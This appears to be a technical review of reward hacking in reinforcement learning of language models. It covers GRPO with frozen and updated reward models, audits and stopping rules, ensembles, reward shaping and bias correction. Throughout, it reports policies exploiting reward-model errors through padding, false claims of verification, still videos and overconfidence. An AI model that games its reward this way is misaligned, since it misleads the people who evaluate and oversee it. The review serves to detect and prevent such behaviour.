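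The check on the wrong answers is less reliable. A rewritten answer counts as wrong if Math-Verify rejects it, but 204 of the 738 answers (28%) that Math-Verify rejected in the test were correct. The share is probably smaller in training, because each rewrite starts from an answer in a format that Math-Verify could read.

These pairs also do not include the policy's own overrated mistakes, because each wrong answer is an edited copy of a correct answer from the current policy. The updates may have worked because the two answers share much of their reasoning but differ in the result, which would train VerifyRM to base its scores on the result rather than the style. The experiment does not test this explanation.

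Accuracy on a fixed test set also cannot explain why the frozen reward model ruined the policy while the updated one supported training. VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7% throughout the updates, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign of stability. The frozen version's accuracy was almost the same, and it stayed at 89.4% because neither its weights nor the test set changed.

A fairer comparison would give the frozen reward model as many rule-checked pairs as the updated one received, made from the starting policy's answers before GRPO began. If the run still collapsed, the benefit would have to come from updating the reward model during training. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that updates with fresh, checked labels prevented this collapse, but not how much of the benefit came from the extra labels.

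The runs that used the rule-based Math-Verify directly as the reward averaged 57.5% and 42.2%, half a point below the runs with the updated reward model. Nearly all the gain over the frozen reward model was therefore available without any reward model. The table gives no margins of error, so the half-point difference may not be real. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a verifier for the task, which essays and advice do not have.

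The iterative experiment in *DeepSeekMath* also can't show whether updating the reward model helped. Shao and colleagues ran two rounds of iteration on the 7-billion-parameter model and found a significant improvement, especially in the first round. But iteration combined more policy training with a new reference model and a reward model trained on new labels. No comparison run gave the policy the same extra training with the old reward model.

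PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, also relies on new labels, but uses them to update a process reward model, which scores the parts of an answer. Such models are natural candidates for freezing because an ordinary one needs labels for individual reasoning steps, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls the cost of collecting these at scale prohibitive. PRIME avoids this cost because it needs only a label for the whole answer.

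It manages this with a construction that *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) sets out. The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\varphi$, and its score for an answer adds up one term per token:

$$r_\varphi(q,o) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\varphi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

Here $\beta$ only sets the scale of the score. Training pushes $\sigma(r_\varphi)$ toward 1 for correct answers and toward 0 for incorrect ones, and each term of the sum is then the reward for its token. The only labels an update needs are a verifier's marks on the current policy's final answers.

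PRIME can be used only where its verifier works. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME applies only to tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, so it doesn't help with the tasks for which developers most need a learned reward.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that the reward model is trained to fit the score of the whole answer, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of its parts. For a correct answer with three steps, step rewards of 1, 0 and 1 add up to 2, and so do 5, −4 and 1. Both sets have the same loss, but the second heavily penalises the middle step. New labels for whole answers correct the total as the policy changes, but they don't directly determine how to divide it among the steps.

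Errors in step rewards can also accumulate, because a step is usually valued by the sum of the rewards that follow it, as in the process-supervised version of GRPO. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, this amplifies the process reward model's errors and lets the policy exploit steps with falsely high scores.

### A faster collapse in video generation

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found a much faster failure when they trained Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator, with a method other than GRPO. Wan2.1 turns noise into video over many small steps, working on compressed data called latents. Their reward model scored the latents before they were decoded into visible video, and they sent its gradient back through the last of the generator's steps to update the generator's weights.

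Under GRPO, a policy learns only from the scores of finished samples. Here, the generator learned from the gradient, which showed how to change each latent to raise its score. This makes errors in the reward model easier to find, so the number of updates before the collapse doesn't indicate how long a GRPO run would remain stable.

Without any restraint, the reward rose to about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos had begun to blur by step 15, and by step 100 they had collapsed. Su and colleagues also tried continuing to train the generator on real videos at the same time. The decline was slower but did not stop:

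| Step | Average reward | Motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The generator had learned to make nearly still videos. Subject consistency rose, probably because a subject that does not move looks the same in every frame. By step 500, the reward model was scoring generated latents higher than real ones, with averages of 0.75 and 0.55.

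A second table in the paper gives different figures for a fixed reward model at step 500, with motion at 67.1 and imaging quality at 60.0. Both tables show a loss of quality, but in different measures.

Updating the reward model did not by itself prevent the collapse. Su and colleagues kept refitting it on the generator's latest samples, together with real videos of known relative quality. In two runs, the motion score rose to 84 and 90, then fell to 17 by step 450 and 19 by step 750. Both runs pushed every latent towards a reward model score of 0.9, but the scores stayed near 0.55, so the push to raise them continued throughout.

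The full method, CoRE, pushes a latent only until it scores as high as a real video for the same prompt, so the reward applied no pressure at 44% of the generator's steps. GRPO keeps pushing unless all the samples in a group score exactly the same. CoRE also pulls the latent's features towards those of the real video.

At step 600, CoRE's motion score was 87, and its average over six quality measures was 84.1, compared with 81.4 for the original generator. Imaging quality was 64.4, still lower than before training. The size of the overall gain is doubtful because an appendix lists two step-600 runs that appear to use the full method, and they average only 81.0 and 81.4 on the six measures. CoRE therefore gives better evidence that updates alone can fail than that the full method improves on the original generator.

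## How can one tell during training that the reward model has stopped being reliable?

The surest way is to have people or a trusted checker label answers from the current policy, then compare the labels with the reward model's scores. The metrics a training run logs by default can't replace these labels, because those metrics depend only on the policy and the reward model.

### What the training curves cannot show

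The average reward rises both when the policy improves and when it exploits an error in the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes a reward model as a lossy compression of what people value, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward and KL curves together don't reveal falling quality, so detecting it requires a separate, trusted evaluation, which developers often omit or run only on the final checkpoint.

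The logged loss is no more informative. *What Broke & Why* warns that a policy loss of zero may mean only that the scores in every group were tied. With one update per batch, GRPO's policy loss is zero even without ties, because every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1 and the advantages in each group sum to zero. The policy still learns, because the gradient is not zero. The guide also found that its training curves trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so damage may begin well before the curves show it.

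### What a benchmark score predicts

A fixed benchmark can't show that a frozen reward model has become unreliable during training. VerifyRM's benchmark score stayed at 89.4% while the policy trained against VerifyRM lost nearly half its accuracy.

A benchmark may still help a developer choose a reward model before training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one from 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives a score of 25%. They also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

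The link was much weaker when the same policy was trained with PPO against 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, prompts matching the PPO run | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, poor scorers | 3 | 6.1, 21.9, 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
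| Built on Tulu, prompts from another source | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a bad result, but among the 14 reward models that scored 49.8 or higher, the correlation between score and result works out at about −0.7, because the three highest scorers, all built on Llama, led to worse results. Those three were also the best of the 17 at choosing among answers from the fixed policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The mismatch here was small, since Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model. The paper reports only the best checkpoint of each run, so the table doesn't show whether any policy got worse later.

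*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already raised the same doubt when it found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and results after training.

Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the training prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies against 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the gold standard. Ranking accuracy correlated below 0.4 with the rise in gold reward, and for some policies the correlation was negative. One reason is that some misrankings do little harm. If a bad answer scores above a good one but still below the policy's average, training won't reinforce it. A measure that ignored such errors usually predicted the rise in gold reward better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Most of these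 runs used RLOO, and Shang and colleagues saw similar results with GRPO.

### Auditing the current policy

Both studies measured reward models before training. To find out whether a reward model is still reliable at a given checkpoint, a developer has to test it on answers from that checkpoint:

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts similar to the training prompts.
2. At the checkpoint, have the policy write a group of answers to each prompt with the same sampling settings as in training. Pick two answers at random from each group.
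3. Ask people, or a checker that training does not use, which answer is better. Hide the scores and shuffle the order. Mix in pairs from earlier checkpoints, so that a change in the labellers' standards does not look like a change in the reward model's accuracy.
4. Have other labellers judge some of the pairs again, to estimate how often labels are wrong.
5. Among the pairs with a clear winner, compute the share that the reward model ranks correctly. Record ties separately.

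The number of pairs depends on how small a fall the developer wants to detect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the accuracies at two checkpoints. A two-sided test at 5% significance, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, needs this many pairs at each checkpoint:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is $7.85 \times 0.37 / 0.01$, or about 290 pairs. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090. Wrong labels also raise the number of pairs needed. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the fall from 80% to 70% looks like a fall from 74% to 66%, and detecting it takes about 510 pairs.

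The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. The 28 pairs in a group of eight answers share a prompt and reuse the same answers, so 290 pairs from 11 groups provide much less information than 290 pairs from 290 groups. Groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect provide no pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and they made up 57% of the groups in the main run of *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. At that rate, a developer who took one such pair from each mixed group would need about 670 groups to get 290 pairs.

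Accuracy counts a narrow misranking as heavily as a wide one, but the same labels can also show whether the update still favours better answers. If $a$ and $b$ are independent answers to one prompt, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{A}(a)-\hat{A}(b))\,(g(a)-g(b))\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{A},\, g)$$

so the average on the left has the same sign as the covariance that determines whether quality rises. Labels reveal only which answer is better, not by how much. The developer can therefore average the advantage of the better answer minus that of the worse one, a rough substitute that one might call the *weighted agreement*. In the earlier group of eight answers, where a worthless one scored 3, the reward model ranked 75% of pairs correctly, but the weighted agreement is −0.48.

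Auditing the reward model takes very little effort if an answer key can check every training answer, as in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. In groups with one right answer among eight, the frozen reward model ranked that answer first 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

A second run used only problems that the policy mostly failed. The reward model's average score was 0.28, although only 17% of answers were right. But it still separated right answers from wrong ones well, and the share of wrong answers that it scored as correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout. So inflated scores are not enough reason to stop a GRPO run if the reward model still ranks answers well. The evidence is limited because the company that built the reward model ran the test itself, and only once for each setting.

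### Comparing current answers with stored ones

Within-group accuracy can recover even though the reward model still makes the same error and the policy is still damaged, as in the earlier example once every answer claimed to have verified its result.

The developer can expose this error by storing the starting policy's answer to each audit prompt and having labellers compare it with a current one. In the example, almost none of the stored answers make the claim and all the current ones do, so the reward model ranks only about 20% of these pairs correctly. The error no longer affects the advantages, since GRPO never compares answers from different checkpoints, but it shows how earlier updates changed the policy.

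The labels also measure quality directly through the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which labellers prefer the current policy's answer to the starting policy's. If the win rate falls from 70% to 60% between two checkpoints, the policy has got worse, even though it still beats the starting policy. By the same formula, detecting that fall takes about 350 prompts per checkpoint. If the win rate falls while the reward model scores the current answer higher on a growing share of prompts, the run shows the usual pattern of overoptimisation.

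Labellers need a standard that covers everything the developer cares about. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* compared small language models with their common ancestor on the same 200 games of Wordle. One model, deliberately trained to collect a flawed proxy reward, solved 64.5% of the games, while the ancestor solved 53.0%. But on a graded measure that gives more credit for faster solutions, the trained model scored 0.207 and the ancestor 0.245. A developer who counted only solved games would have concluded that the training had improved the model.

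### Cheaper warning signs

Collecting hundreds of labels every few steps would be too expensive, so a developer also needs cheaper signs that an audit is due.

One option is to score the same answers with a second reward model that training does not use. If the second model's scores fall while the training reward keeps rising, the policy may be exploiting an error that only the first model makes. This check misses errors that both models share. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers by the model they were built on, so the second reward model should have a different base model and different training data. The evidence for this check is indirect, because Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward models helped to prevent overoptimisation, but they used the ensemble as the reward rather than to detect when a reward model had become unreliable.

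A sudden jump in the average score can reveal an exploit that spreads quickly, as it did when VerifyRM's average rose to nearly 1.0. Watching for jumps misses slow exploits, and a policy that learns something useful can also produce a jump. High scores are only moderately good at identifying individual hacked answers. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a hacked answer ranks above an ordinary one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The proxy score's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.72 on three kinds of hacking.

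Growing length can reveal padding but not most other exploits. In the same tests, simple rules such as length reached 0.79 when the reward favoured long answers, but only 0.58 and 0.63 on the other two kinds of hacking. Length also grows for good reasons. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the average answer grew from 837 tokens to 1,056 with the frozen reward model and to 1,049 with the answer key as the reward. A more specific check is whether longer wrong answers score higher. In the run on hard problems they scored lower, with a correlation of −0.48 between length and reward, so the reward model was not rewarding padding.

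KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not whether it has improved. The Wordle study tested a related measure of how much can be learned about one policy from another's recorded games. This measure fell to 0.00 for every hacking policy, but it also fell to 0.03 for the best honest one, low enough to trigger the same warning. None of the six diagnostics was specific to hacking once the comparison included an honest policy with similar divergence. These results come from a single run with a half-billion-parameter model, and the hacking policies were trained to imitate a scripted player after seven attempts to produce them with GRPO had failed. KL can also miss a decline, as in the legal-reasoning run, where accuracy fell while logged KL stayed below 0.01.

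When the spread of scores within groups shrinks, the reward model's errors may make up a growing share of the advantages. But the spread also shrinks when the policy succeeds on most prompts, and it can widen when an exploit appears in only some of a group's answers. The reason for using the spread as a warning sign comes more from how GRPO calculates advantages than from experiments.

Other detectors use a network's internal activations. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a policy to find exploits in a frozen reward model and an auditor to recognise them from the reward model's activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) monitors the policy's activations instead and often detects reward hacking while the text still looks harmless.

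*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives more direct evidence that developers can use an alarm to decide when to stop training. It used an outlier detector called MOP to stop training Llama2-7B early. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy much better than one from an ordinary run with the same reward model, and also better than one trained with a KL penalty.

### Inferring which features training has rewarded

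None of the simple signs identifies the exploit. Beigi and colleagues work backwards from the policy's behaviour to the features that training rewarded. Their method rearranges the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to recover the score:

$$r(q,o) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{trained}(o \mid q)}{\pi_{start}(o \mid q)} + c(q)$$

where $c(q)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. They show a network five answers to a prompt, one by the trained policy and four by the starting policy, and train it to pick out the first. To do this well, the network has to learn the score up to that constant and the scale $\beta$.

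A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then splits the recovered score into contributions from separate features, only a few of which are active in any answer. Finally, Beigi and colleagues take 100 to 500 answers known to be hacked and flag each feature whose contribution to their scores is more than two standard deviations above its normal level.

Across five reward models, the recovered scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. The flagged features detected hacked answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the proxy score. The features were also readable, and where the reward favoured length, the 22 flagged features fell into four families: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

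The method has so far been run only after training, and collecting hacked examples requires some idea of what the exploit looks like. A developer could apply the first two stages to a checkpoint without hacked examples and inspect the features that contribute most, but Beigi and colleagues did not test this. This check would also need many answers, since the rank correlation was 0.89 with 50,000 pairs but only 0.79 with 5,000. The derivation assumes a KL penalty, so the method has less theoretical support in GRPO runs without one.

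### A stopping rule

A developer with 300 audit prompts could combine these checks as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Before training, store the starting policy's answer to each prompt and measure within-group accuracy.
2. Every 50 steps, or as soon as a cheap warning sign changes sharply, save the checkpoint. Collect 300 labels within groups and 300 against the stored answers.
3. Pause training if the win rate is at least 8 points below its best earlier value, or if the weighted agreement is not clearly above zero (its 95% confidence interval includes zero or lies below it).
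4. Repeat the failed check on 300 new prompts. For the win rate, test both the current checkpoint and the best earlier one. If the check fails again, stop training against this reward model and go back to the checkpoint with the best win rate. Otherwise resume.
5. If only within-group accuracy has fallen by 8 points or more, continue but audit every 25 steps.

A less accurate reward model can still improve the policy, so falling accuracy alone is not a reason to stop the run. A weighted agreement near zero may mean that the answers in each group are now equally good. Stopping makes sense in that case too, since further training would mostly reinforce errors.

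The 8-point threshold is about twice the standard error of the difference between two win rates. If the true win rate falls from 70% to 60%, a single audit will trigger a pause about 70% of the time. The repeat check matters because the highest of several noisy win rates tends to overstate the true rate. Excluding repeat checks, a 400-step run would need about 5,100 labels, equal to about 8% of the 66,000 comparisons used to train DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model.

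The rule works only if labellers notice flaws that the reward model misses. If both overrate confident answers, the win rate will rise along with the score. The audit prompts must also resemble the training prompts, and the damage must be widespread. An exploit that affects 1% of prompts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 prompts, but it can lower the win rate by only about one point. Quality must also fall slowly enough for an audit every 50 steps to catch the decline before much training is wasted. Su and colleagues' videos had begun to blur by step 15, so audits should be more frequent at the start of a run with an untested reward model.

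## What keeps a frozen reward model usable for longer?

A developer can keep a frozen reward model usable for longer by improving it before training or by changing how GRPO uses its scores. In most published tests, these methods delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it. Some methods that worked well with PPO have little or no effect under GRPO, because GRPO normalises the scores.

### The case for freezing

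A frozen reward model scores every checkpoint the same way. An answer that scores 2 at step 100 still scores 2 at step 1,000, so a developer can repeat a run with a different learning rate and compare the scores directly. Updating the reward model spoils this comparison. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves an additive constant undetermined, so an update can shift every score even if the policy has not changed.

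Freezing a reward model also saves labels. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) accept that labelling the policy's new answers and retraining on them can make a reward model more reliable, but they object that this continually requires human labels and computing time. If a developer runs GRPO ten times to choose a KL coefficient, a frozen reward model needs only one labelled data set for all ten runs. If the reward model is updated during training, each run needs its own labels because each policy writes different answers.

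Updates can also make a reward model worse. New labels contain mistakes, and a network trained on the latest answers may lose accuracy on older ones. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. A frozen reward model's errors stay the same, so a developer who finds one can correct for it and reuse the correction in later runs. But the policy has the whole run to find the errors the developer missed.

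### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one may not fool the others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in three ways:

$$R_{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{worst} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{var} = R_{mean} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{mean})^2$$

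Suppose the five reward models give a good answer scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and a bad answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. The bad answer has the higher mean, 2.4 to 2.0, but the good answer has the higher worst-case score, 1.9 to 1. The good answer also has the higher variance-penalised score, 2.0 to −1.5 with $\lambda = 0.5$.

With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Overoptimisation did not occur with the worst-case or variance-penalised scores, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy. With PPO, the worst-case and variance-penalised scores reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it.

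Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, so they could compare ensembles that differed in pretraining with ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task, the average single reward model produced a win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. An ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining reached 90%.

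Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In PPO runs on a helpfulness task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists were about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Penalizing disagreement between the reward models can't stop such exploits, because the models agree on them.

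A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. If each of $k$ reward models has an error with standard deviation $\sigma_X$, and any two errors have correlation $c$, the mean score has an error variance of

$$\sigma_X^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

In the earlier case, quality and error both had a spread of 0.3, and the reward model ranked 75% of pairs correctly. Averaging five reward models with independent errors raises this to 87%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five raises it to only 79%, and adding more models cannot raise it much above 80%.

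In a more recent test, a model trained on the combined judgements of several evaluators also collapsed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that the reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but that the model's accuracy on GSM8K still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that each reward model can add its own constant to its scores for all the answers to a prompt, which makes the worst-case score (the minimum) and the median meaningless. If one reward model scores every answer 5 points higher than the others do, it will hardly ever supply the minimum, so the ensemble in effect loses a member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. A developer using GRPO could instead subtract each reward model's group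 mean before taking the minimum. The mean score needs no correction, because the constants average to a single constant, which cancels when GRPO computes the advantages.

### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every answer five times. Weight averaging combines the models into one, which scores each answer only once. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network, with different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints, and then averaged their weights. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a useless model, but shared pretraining keeps these networks close enough together that averaging two of them gives a model at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies.

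Weight averaging also reduces the influence of wrong labels. In a simplified two-layer analysis, Ramé and colleagues show that if a fraction $p$ of the runs learn some feature, an ensemble gives it a weight proportional to $p$, while weight averaging gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. A mistake that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its influence in an ensemble but only 4% after weight averaging. Neither method reduces the influence of a mistake that every run learns.

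Ramé and colleagues trained a policy on a summarisation task against an average of reward models, and it beat a policy trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. They used a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. Their measure of true quality still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise peak quality.

Weight averaging needs models with shared pretraining, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members' pretraining differs. A developer therefore has to choose between scoring with less compute and using models whose errors vary more. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews some compromises, such as one shared network with several outputs, or one network with several LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights). It reports that ensembles of adapters resist reward hacking better than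 ensembles of outputs.

### Reshaping the scores

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and transform its scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the transformed reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They reason that very high scores are the ones most likely to come from exploits, and that they also make PPO's critic unstable. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference answer and applies the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry model:

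$$r' = \sigma(r - r_{ref})$$

The result is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that the policy's answer beats the reference answer.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO for one pass over the data. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained policy to the starting one on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for length. The last column is derived from the advantage formula and shows whether the transformation would make any difference under GRPO.

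| Transformation | Win rate after PPO | Changes GRPO's advantages? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | – |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | Yes |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% | No |
| Rescale so that the running minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1 | 67.0% | No |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 47.6% | Yes |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | Yes |

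Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum was the second-best method in this comparison, but it would have no effect under GRPO because the rescaling is linear and cancels in the advantages. It probably helped PPO because smaller rewards make the critic's task easier and the KL penalty relatively stronger.

Clipping the reward failed, perhaps because the limit depended on the running mean and so rose with the policy's scores. But a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking in a separate PPO experiment.

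A fixed cap or a sigmoid does affect GRPO, because it changes the spacing between scores. In the earlier example, the reward model gave scores of 0, 1, 2 and 10 to four answers with true qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The next table shows how each transformation affects that group. The last column is the covariance between advantage and true quality, which cannot exceed 1.12 for these answers.

| Transformation | Advantages | Covariance |
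|---|---|---|
| None, or any linear rescaling | −0.82, −0.57, −0.32, 1.70 | 0.98 |
| Cap at 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 1.12 |
| Cap at 1 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Sigmoid, with a reference score of 0 | −1.49, −0.25, 0.55, 1.19 | 1.10 |

A cap set at the right level removes the error completely, but one set too low hides real differences between the better answers. A cap can also turn a harmful update into a helpful one. In the earlier group of eight answers, where a worthless answer scored 3 and the best one scored 1.0, capping scores at 1.0 raises the covariance from −0.18 to 0.06. But the worthless answer still ties for the top score, so GRPO reinforces it as strongly as the best one.

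GRPO undoes much of the levelling-off the sigmoid is meant to provide. Suppose the policy has improved until a group's four answers score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. The sigmoid squeezes these scores between 0.993 and 0.9997, so PPO would have little left to gain. But GRPO divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. Training continues at full strength, though it now mostly discourages the worst answer. If seven answers tie and the eighth is overrated, the eighth answer's advantage is 2.65 with or without the sigmoid.

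This may partly explain why Fu and colleagues saw a smaller benefit from PAR under GRPO than under PPO. They attribute the difference to the critic, which PAR stabilises and GRPO doesn't have. VerifyRM collapsed even though its scores were already probabilities between 0 and 1, which is further evidence that limiting the reward is not enough.

The sigmoid should be more useful with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so scores that have levelled off produce small advantages, as intended. The sigmoid also limits the effect of extreme errors. In the earlier example of an answer overrated by 100 points, it cuts the advantage from 87.5 to 0.44 if the other seven answers score the same as the reference. Fu and colleagues did not test the sigmoid with Dr. GRPO.

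Even with PPO, PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the average reward levels off. This is risky with GRPO, because VerifyRM's average reward also levelled off, near 1.0, after the policy had learned to exploit the reward model.

### Correcting a known bias

Subtracting a penalty for length may help when a reward model is known to overrate long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this with GRPO in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy for 600 steps against a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model. They did four runs each with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens.

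The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the harm. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. When a correction removes the gain from one feature, the policy shifts towards another that the reward model also overrates.

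GRPO's normalisation may have contributed. The advantages always have the same total spread, so when a penalty varies within a group, less of that spread comes from the reward model's scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, response lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the two are independent. A penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens then accounts for half the variance of the combined reward. A penalty of 8 points accounts for 80%, so GRPO mostly trains the policy to be brief.

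Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. They found that none of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough evidence to make this distinction. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness.

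### Training on answers that fool the reward model

In adversarial training, a developer looks for exploits in the reward model before the GRPO run begins. The developer trains a temporary policy to get high scores for bad answers, labels those answers, and adds them to the preference data as rejected answers. The reward model is then retrained on this data and frozen. The temporary policy resembles the attacking policy in *Adversarial Reward Auditing*.

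Adding training pairs in which a trick loses addresses the shortage of rare answers in the training data. A data set of 66,000 pairs contains 132,000 answers, so a trick that occurs in one answer in 10,000 appears only about 13 times. Adding 1,000 pairs in which the trick loses would put it in about 1.5% of the pairs, often enough for errors on it to affect the training loss noticeably.

However, the attacking policy finds only some of the exploits, and the final policy may find others. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, new agents found loopholes that remained after an earlier agent's full training. The developer also needs a reliable way to identify the bad answers. Using disagreement between reward models instead of human labels would miss every error the models share.

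### Giving the reward model more to go on

An ordinary reward model scores an answer in one pass, from the prompt and the answer alone. Giving it a reference answer to compare against can make it far more accurate on a benchmark, as it did for VerifyRM, but the policy trained against the frozen VerifyRM still collapsed.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as "states the correct dose" or "mentions the main side effect", and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Rubrics make the standard explicit and produce ties. With four equally weighted criteria, only five scores are possible, so equally good answers often get the same score and GRPO has no small differences to enlarge. However, a model still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings in which policies exploit a judge's blind spots or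 comply selectively, meeting the criteria the judge checks and neglecting the rest.

A reasoning reward model writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. The one in *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works in two stages. It first picks the few criteria that matter most for a pair of answers and notes possible faults, then rereads both answers with those faults in mind. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 84.2% on three reward-model benchmarks, while the best ordinary reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8%. Removing the second stage lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks.

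The extra accuracy takes much more computing time. On two H100 processors, the two-stage reward models took 9.5 to 15.9 seconds per comparison, while an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model took 0.015 seconds. One of DeepSeek-AI's sampling phases has 8,192 answers. Comparing each with a single reference answer, one at a time, would take the faster two-stage model about 22 hours and the ordinary model about two minutes. Jiao and colleagues reply that a training system can score answers while it does other work, but this avoids the delay only if enough processors share the scoring.

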